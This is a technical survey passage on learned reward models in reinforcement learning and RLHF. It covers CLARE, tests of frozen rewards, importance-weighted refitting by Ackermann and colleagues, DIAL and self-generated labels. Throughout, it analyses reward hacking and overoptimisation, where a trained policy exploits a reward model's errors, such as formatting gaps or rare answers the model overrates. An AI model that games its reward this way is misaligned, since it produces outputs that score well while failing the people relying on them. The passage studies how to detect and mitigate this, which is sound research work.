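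A reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses do more damage when a policy is trained against it, because training favors high-scoring responses. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 unfamiliar responses are equally good. The highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. Reinforcement learning then makes similar responses more common, and if the reward model is frozen, nothing corrects the error.

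*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which the robot can't collect new rollouts. It uses a small set of expert data, a larger set of mixed quality, and a learned simulator of the robot's physics. Its loss lowers the reward on simulated rollouts and raises it on the expert data, as usual. It also raises the reward on each recorded state and action in the combined data by an adjustable weight β (unrelated to the allowance above). Anything that appears only in simulation therefore tends to have a low reward, which keeps the policy near real data.

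These weights also change what the policy learns to imitate. If half the recorded data comes from the expert and β is 1 everywhere, the target is 75 per cent expert behaviour and 25 per cent from the weaker source. Yue and colleagues choose β to minimise an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the expert. The bound sums the simulator's errors, the policy's distance from the expert data, and the error due to having few demonstrations. They report significant gains over earlier offline methods on simulated robots, especially with small datasets.

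The bound is loose because it multiplies the simulator's average error by 2γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, this factor is 198, so an error of 1 per cent adds 1.98 to the bound, while the largest possible shortfall is 2.

For text, the simulator's error is zero because adding a token to a response has only one possible result. The bound is then smallest when the policy matches the expert data alone, which means setting β to zero and using the ordinary maximum-entropy method. CLARE's theory therefore gives no reason to reward mediocre text just because it is in the dataset. CLARE's general caution still applies to a frozen reward model, because the model's scores are most reliable near the rollouts it trained on. A KL penalty against the policy that produced those rollouts keeps a new policy close to them.

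Xu and Denil also propose ignoring the reward where it is unreliable. They train a second classifier to recognise situations like those in the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero wherever the classifier's output is 0.5 or less. This works only if rewards are never negative. With scores such as log p, zero would be the highest possible reward, so the policy would learn to produce unfamiliar text. An engineer would have to replace unreliable scores with a low value instead.

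### Testing a finished reward

A good policy at the end of training is weak evidence of a good reward, as the almond results showed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested rewards learned from preferences in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks. Some of these rewards could not be used to train a new policy from scratch. The usual evaluation might have missed this because it looks only at the policy trained alongside the reward. The severity of the problem depended on the reward model's design and on the mix of rollouts in its training data. They call for more evaluations that train a new policy on the learned reward.

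The basic test is to freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it with a different random seed, and measure the result by a standard the reward model never used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such a test for rewards corrected through feedback in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies were near-optimal in all three, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for substantially more steps than the original policy had. The paper recommends using the same number of steps as in the reward's own training. This is reasonable when using a fragile reward, but a test should train for longer, because the point at which true performance starts to fall shows how much optimisation the reward can withstand.

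Wu and colleagues tested rePIRL this way. They froze the reward model trained alongside Qwen3-4B-Base and used it, with no outcome reward, to train a fresh copy of the same base model on MATH. The new policy improved substantially on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, and did about as well as one trained on outcome rewards. This is much better than the pouring result, and it suggests that a learned process reward can be reused on new problems without known answers.

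However, the frozen reward wasn't enough on its own. The main text says the policy was trained solely on the process reward, but the appendix adds a format reward to reduce reward hacking, which is 0 if the output matches a required pattern and −1 otherwise. In the original training, the outcome reward probably discouraged bad formatting, since the program that checks answers can't give credit if it can't find one. If so, the frozen reward model had never needed to penalise badly formatted answers. A run without the format reward would show how far the policy could exploit this gap.

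The test was also easy because the new policy started from the same model as the old one. Its early rollouts therefore resembled those in the reward model's training data. A policy from a different model family would make different mistakes and test the reward on rollouts less like that data.

Ranking finished answers takes less compute than training another policy. Wu and colleagues sampled answers to AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and chose the one with the highest average token score. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of samples and stayed above that of majority voting, which picks the most common answer. If accuracy had begun to fall, it would have shown that the reward model was overrating bad answers, because more candidates give errors in the reward more chances to affect which one is chosen. But these candidates again came from a model familiar to the reward model. R-AIRL also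 passed a harder test, in which reward models built on Llama and Qwen3 ranked answers from Qwen2.5.

An engineer can test directly whether the reward model relies on style, which neither ranking nor retraining does, by comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt in two sets of pairs. In the matched set, both answers have about the same length and layout. In the crossed set, the wrong answer has the expert's style and the right one doesn't.

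The four-solution example shows why both the matched and crossed sets are necessary. The early classifier ranks every matched pair correctly but gets the crossed pair wrong, so a matched test alone would miss its preference for formal writing. The weighted reward also ranks every matched pair correctly, but it scores the two crossed solutions equally. The later classifier gives both solutions in every matched pair the same score, which shows that it no longer measures correctness. With 400 pairs in each set, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so even a moderate dependence on style would be visible.

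## Reweighting old preference data for a changed policy

Many reward models learn from people's comparisons instead of expert rollouts, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model learns to give that answer the higher score, using the pairwise loss that Zeng and colleagues adapted for expert answers. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model and trains on the learned reward.

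As a policy trains, its answers look less and less like the ones that people compared. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024), the average answer grew from 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, probably by mistake.) The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as a distribution mismatch. The labels are still correct, but many concern answers that the policy no longer writes. The paper therefore refits the reward model to the same comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write.

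### Why a good fit to old answers can be wrong for new ones

Suppose a reward model for summaries can only add or subtract a fixed amount per sentence, and people like two-sentence summaries best and one-sentence summaries least.

| | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Old policy's probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New policy's probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

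Most of the old policy's pairs that differ in length compare one sentence with two, so the best fit adds 1.3 points for each added sentence. The policy then learns to write more. Most of its pairs now compare two sentences with three, and the best fit to those subtracts 0.37 points for each added sentence. More labels on the old summaries would only make the 1.3 more precise. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, because it converges to the wrong value as the data grows.

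A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn 0, 2 and 1 from either policy, given enough labels. Ackermann and colleagues' argument therefore applies only if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. This is surely true of every real reward model, but a large network's errors may come more from having too few labelled examples of the answers the policy now writes, and reweighting can't add any.

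### The weight for a pair

For a pair of answers a and b, the weight is

w(a, b) = [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] × [π_new(b) / π_old(b)]

The probability that a person prefers a to b doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the importance weight. In the example, comparisons between two-sentence and three-sentence responses get a weight of 10, those between one-sentence and two-sentence responses get 0.1, and those between one-sentence and three-sentence responses get 1. With enough data, the weighted fit gives the correct −0.37.

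The corrected reward is accurate only for outputs close to those of the current policy. It ranks one-sentence summaries highest, although people like them least, so the policy mustn't move far before the next refit of the reward model.

This weight, like exp(r)/q in the expert-and-policy method, divides by the text's probability under the policy that generated it, and can become extreme for the same reasons. But its numerator is another known probability, so the average weight is 1, there is no Z to estimate, and the weights stay fixed while the reward model trains.

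A perfectly flexible reward model needs importance weights to learn from expert and policy rollouts, but not to learn from labelled pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same policy, so the reward model can't lower its loss by learning to recognise the author, though it can still learn the labellers' stylistic preferences. The disadvantage of labelled pairs is that someone must compare new policy rollouts before the reward model can train on them, whereas the expert-and-policy method can use them immediately.

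### What the error bound guarantees

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4Wℜ + WC √((2/N) ln(2/δ))

The excess loss is the refitted model's loss on the new policy's pairs, minus the lowest loss any reward model of the same form could achieve on them. N is the number of labelled pairs, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. The *Rademacher complexity* ℜ measures how easily reward models of this form could fit random labels. W is the largest weight a pair can have.

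Both terms shrink as N grows but are proportional to W. With the 278,496 pairs from the experiments, rewards between −5 and 5 (which makes C about 10), and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is about 0.05 × W. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing useful once W exceeds about 13. For answers of 106 tokens, W reaches that level if every token in just one possible pair has become 1.2 per cent more likely.

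The guarantee is therefore weakest when the policy has changed most, which is also when the correction is most needed. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. But the proof also assumes that the new policy is fixed in advance, while in practice the policy has been trained on a reward model fitted to these same comparisons.

The method also requires the old policy to give a nonzero probability to anything the new one can write. Language models meet this condition because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The weights are therefore finite, but they can still be useless. If the log-probabilities of tokens have shifted independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 278,496 pairs are equivalent to about 33,000 equally weighted ones, by the log-normal approximation. With a standard deviation of 0.2 they are equivalent to about 58, and with 0.3 a single pair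 may have most of the weight.

Weights also can't correct the reward of an answer that isn't in the data. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with low training error can lead to a policy with high *regret*, meaning one that performs far worse than the best policy.

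Suppose the old policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 0.7 points above everything else. This barely affects the training error, and there is a 57 per cent chance that none of the 278,496 pairs contains such an answer. But under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. With β at 0.05, a value that Ackermann and colleagues use, the bad answer becomes 1.2 million times as likely relative to the rest, and the best policy writes it more than half the time.

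### Retraining in stages

Ideally, the reward model would be refitted after every policy update, which is far too expensive. Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons without weights, and train the policy on it for k updates.
2. Compute the probability of every labelled answer under the current policy and the original one, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
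3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset the optimiser and PPO's extra network, the value network, because both are adapted to the old reward.
5. Train the policy for another k updates, then return to step 2.

In the language-model experiments, each stage lasts 100,000 training samples, and most runs have two or three stages. In theory, it is best to refit as often as possible, but shorter stages did worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the new value network is too inaccurate at the start of each stage.

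They first tried the method with unmodified weights on a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane. The reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, so it can't represent the whole surface. Standard PPO improved and then stagnated, while the staged method came close to the best policy in three rounds. This result supports the theory in a setting where the reward model is much too simple and each action is just two numbers, so the weights are far more manageable than they are for text.

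### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

The preference labels in the language-model experiments came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, not from people. The same model evaluated the results, and the table gives the percentage of answers that it scored above the dataset's reference answer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or new rollouts. The 6.9B model was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

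| Task and policy | Fine-tuned | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, 2 stages | Corrected, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
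| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row is the best evidence because it averages three runs, while the other rows come from single runs. The first row's gain over PPO is 10.7 points, and the standard deviations between runs are 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor PPO run that did worse than DPO. The gains on chat are only about 3 points.

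Because the same model labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, the results show that the policy learned that model's preferences, which people may not share. The result held when a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, did both jobs, with Pythia 1B scoring 57.0 per cent with PPO and 70.4 per cent with three stages. With fewer labelled pairs, the method still beat PPO, but DPO beat both when labels were very scarce.

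The three-stage run took modestly longer than plain PPO, at 653 minutes against 549 on eight A100 GPUs. Calculating the weights takes about 10 minutes per refit. In a single run, two further stages raised the Pythia 1B score on summaries from 71.7 to 74.9 per cent, with almost all of the gain in the first of the two.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested weighted preference optimisation, an earlier method that multiplies the DPO loss by the new policy's probabilities without dividing by the old policy's. This correction is valid only if the old policy was uniform, the same condition under which roboticists could safely drop the division by q. The method did better than DPO in only three of the six settings in Ackermann and colleagues' table, although they say it consistently improved on DPO.

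### How much the weights contributed

The weights in these experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the old policy's density in the denominator with a mixture of 90 per cent old and 10 per cent new, then raised each weight to the power 0.001. The mixture limits a weight to 10, and the power reduces that limit to 1.002. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy still gets a weight of 0.90.

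They suggest that a power of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios for their 106-token answers. A pair of these answers has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean would need a power of about 0.005. Their smaller power makes the weights flatter than the geometric mean would.

Changing the KL reference probably explains much of the gain. These are single runs of Pythia 1B on summaries:

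| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the new KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5 |
| Full method, 2 stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, 3 stages | 71.7 |

The new reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points. If every stage ran to convergence on the same reward, moving the reference each time would be the same as dividing the penalty by the number of stages. But a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty for plain PPO, and no setting matched the full method, although they hadn't tuned the penalty for their own method. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They find that resetting the reference leads the policy to flatter regions,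 where small changes in its parameters matter less and the reward model is more accurate.

The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from refitting alone. Two reward models trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may lose that advantage when the second replaces it. The experiments don't include a refit with all weights equal to 1 and everything else unchanged, which would help separate these explanations. Raising the power from 0.001 to 0.03 changed the win rate irregularly, between 70.0 and 74.4 per cent. The experiments are good evidence for the staged procedure as a whole, but weak evidence that importance weights improve a reward model for text.

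### Holding the policy near the data

The usual KL penalty slows the policy's drift from the labelled answers but doesn't correct for it, and it also discourages good changes. Moving the reference policy allows more improvement, but the policy can then drift further from the labelled answers with every stage.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and limits the influence of its least reliable scores. For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the score from above average to below, or the reverse. Answers that need only a small change have less influence on the policy update. This method had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests on summaries and chat, and it doesn't need the old comparisons. It can't detect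 errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

### Adapting the reward model's features

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled answers from the current policy. Its method, DIAL, adds to the reward model a critic that estimates the *Wasserstein distance* between the internal features of old and new answers. This is the smallest average distance that one set of features would have to move to match the other. DIAL trains the reward model to reduce this distance while still predicting the old labels.

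They tried it during PPO on 227 prompts that test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new answer to each prompt, and the reward model adapted to these answers. In three runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward and did better on held-out prompts. The result is encouraging, but the test is small and the task has only two outcomes, to comply or to refuse.

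Wu and Choudhury bound the error on new answers by the error on old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. The bound requires human preferences to change smoothly between similar answers, but changing one sign in a proof may reverse people's preference even though the two versions look much alike. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the related danger that the network may align old and new answers by a shortcut and fail to transfer what makes an answer good.

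Matching the features can also hide real improvement. Suppose half of the old answers were correct and 90 per cent of the new ones are. If the features match perfectly, the two sets have the same distribution of scores. A reward model that scored every old answer correctly would then score at least 40 per cent of the new answers as wrong even though they are correct. Pair weights avoid this problem because they don't force the features to match.

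### Making up labels or collecting new ones

Lang and colleagues generate preference labels from agreement among the policy's answers. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the highest-scoring answer in that group becomes the winner and a random answer from another group becomes the loser. Prompts with less agreement, such as a request to describe the life of Charles II, get no label. They then train the reward model on these pairs and the human-labeled ones.

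The new labels agreed with the simulated annotator used as the standard for 59 per cent of the pairs. The old reward model ranked two random answers correctly 56 per cent of the time. The new labels therefore contain little information, and if a policy has learned to make the same mistake every time, the method would label that mistake as the winner. The method still raised the simulated win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, from 46.8 to 50.2 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues, who had to write their own implementation, later found that it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs, compared with 62.9 per cent for PPO.

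Only new human comparisons show what people think of the current policy's answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described collecting them during training and periodically refitting the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds in theory that labelling answers from a policy closer to the current one can reduce the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers it scores. The drawbacks are cost, delay and, as Lang and colleagues point out, the work of keeping labels consistent over a long project.

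Old and new labels can share one weighted loss. If a share αₖ of the pairs comes from policy k, the denominator of the weight is Σ αₖ πₖ(a) πₖ(b). The two probabilities have to be multiplied before averaging over policies, because the same policy wrote both answers in each pair. Ackermann and colleagues tested only pairs from a single, known policy.

The unflattened weights can also help an engineer decide when to pay for new labels. Calculating them for the existing comparisons takes little compute, so the engineer could check the effective sample size after each stage. If 278,496 pairs have an effective sample size of only 58, it makes more sense to have people compare a few thousand current answers than to flatten the weights until the old pairs look usable again.
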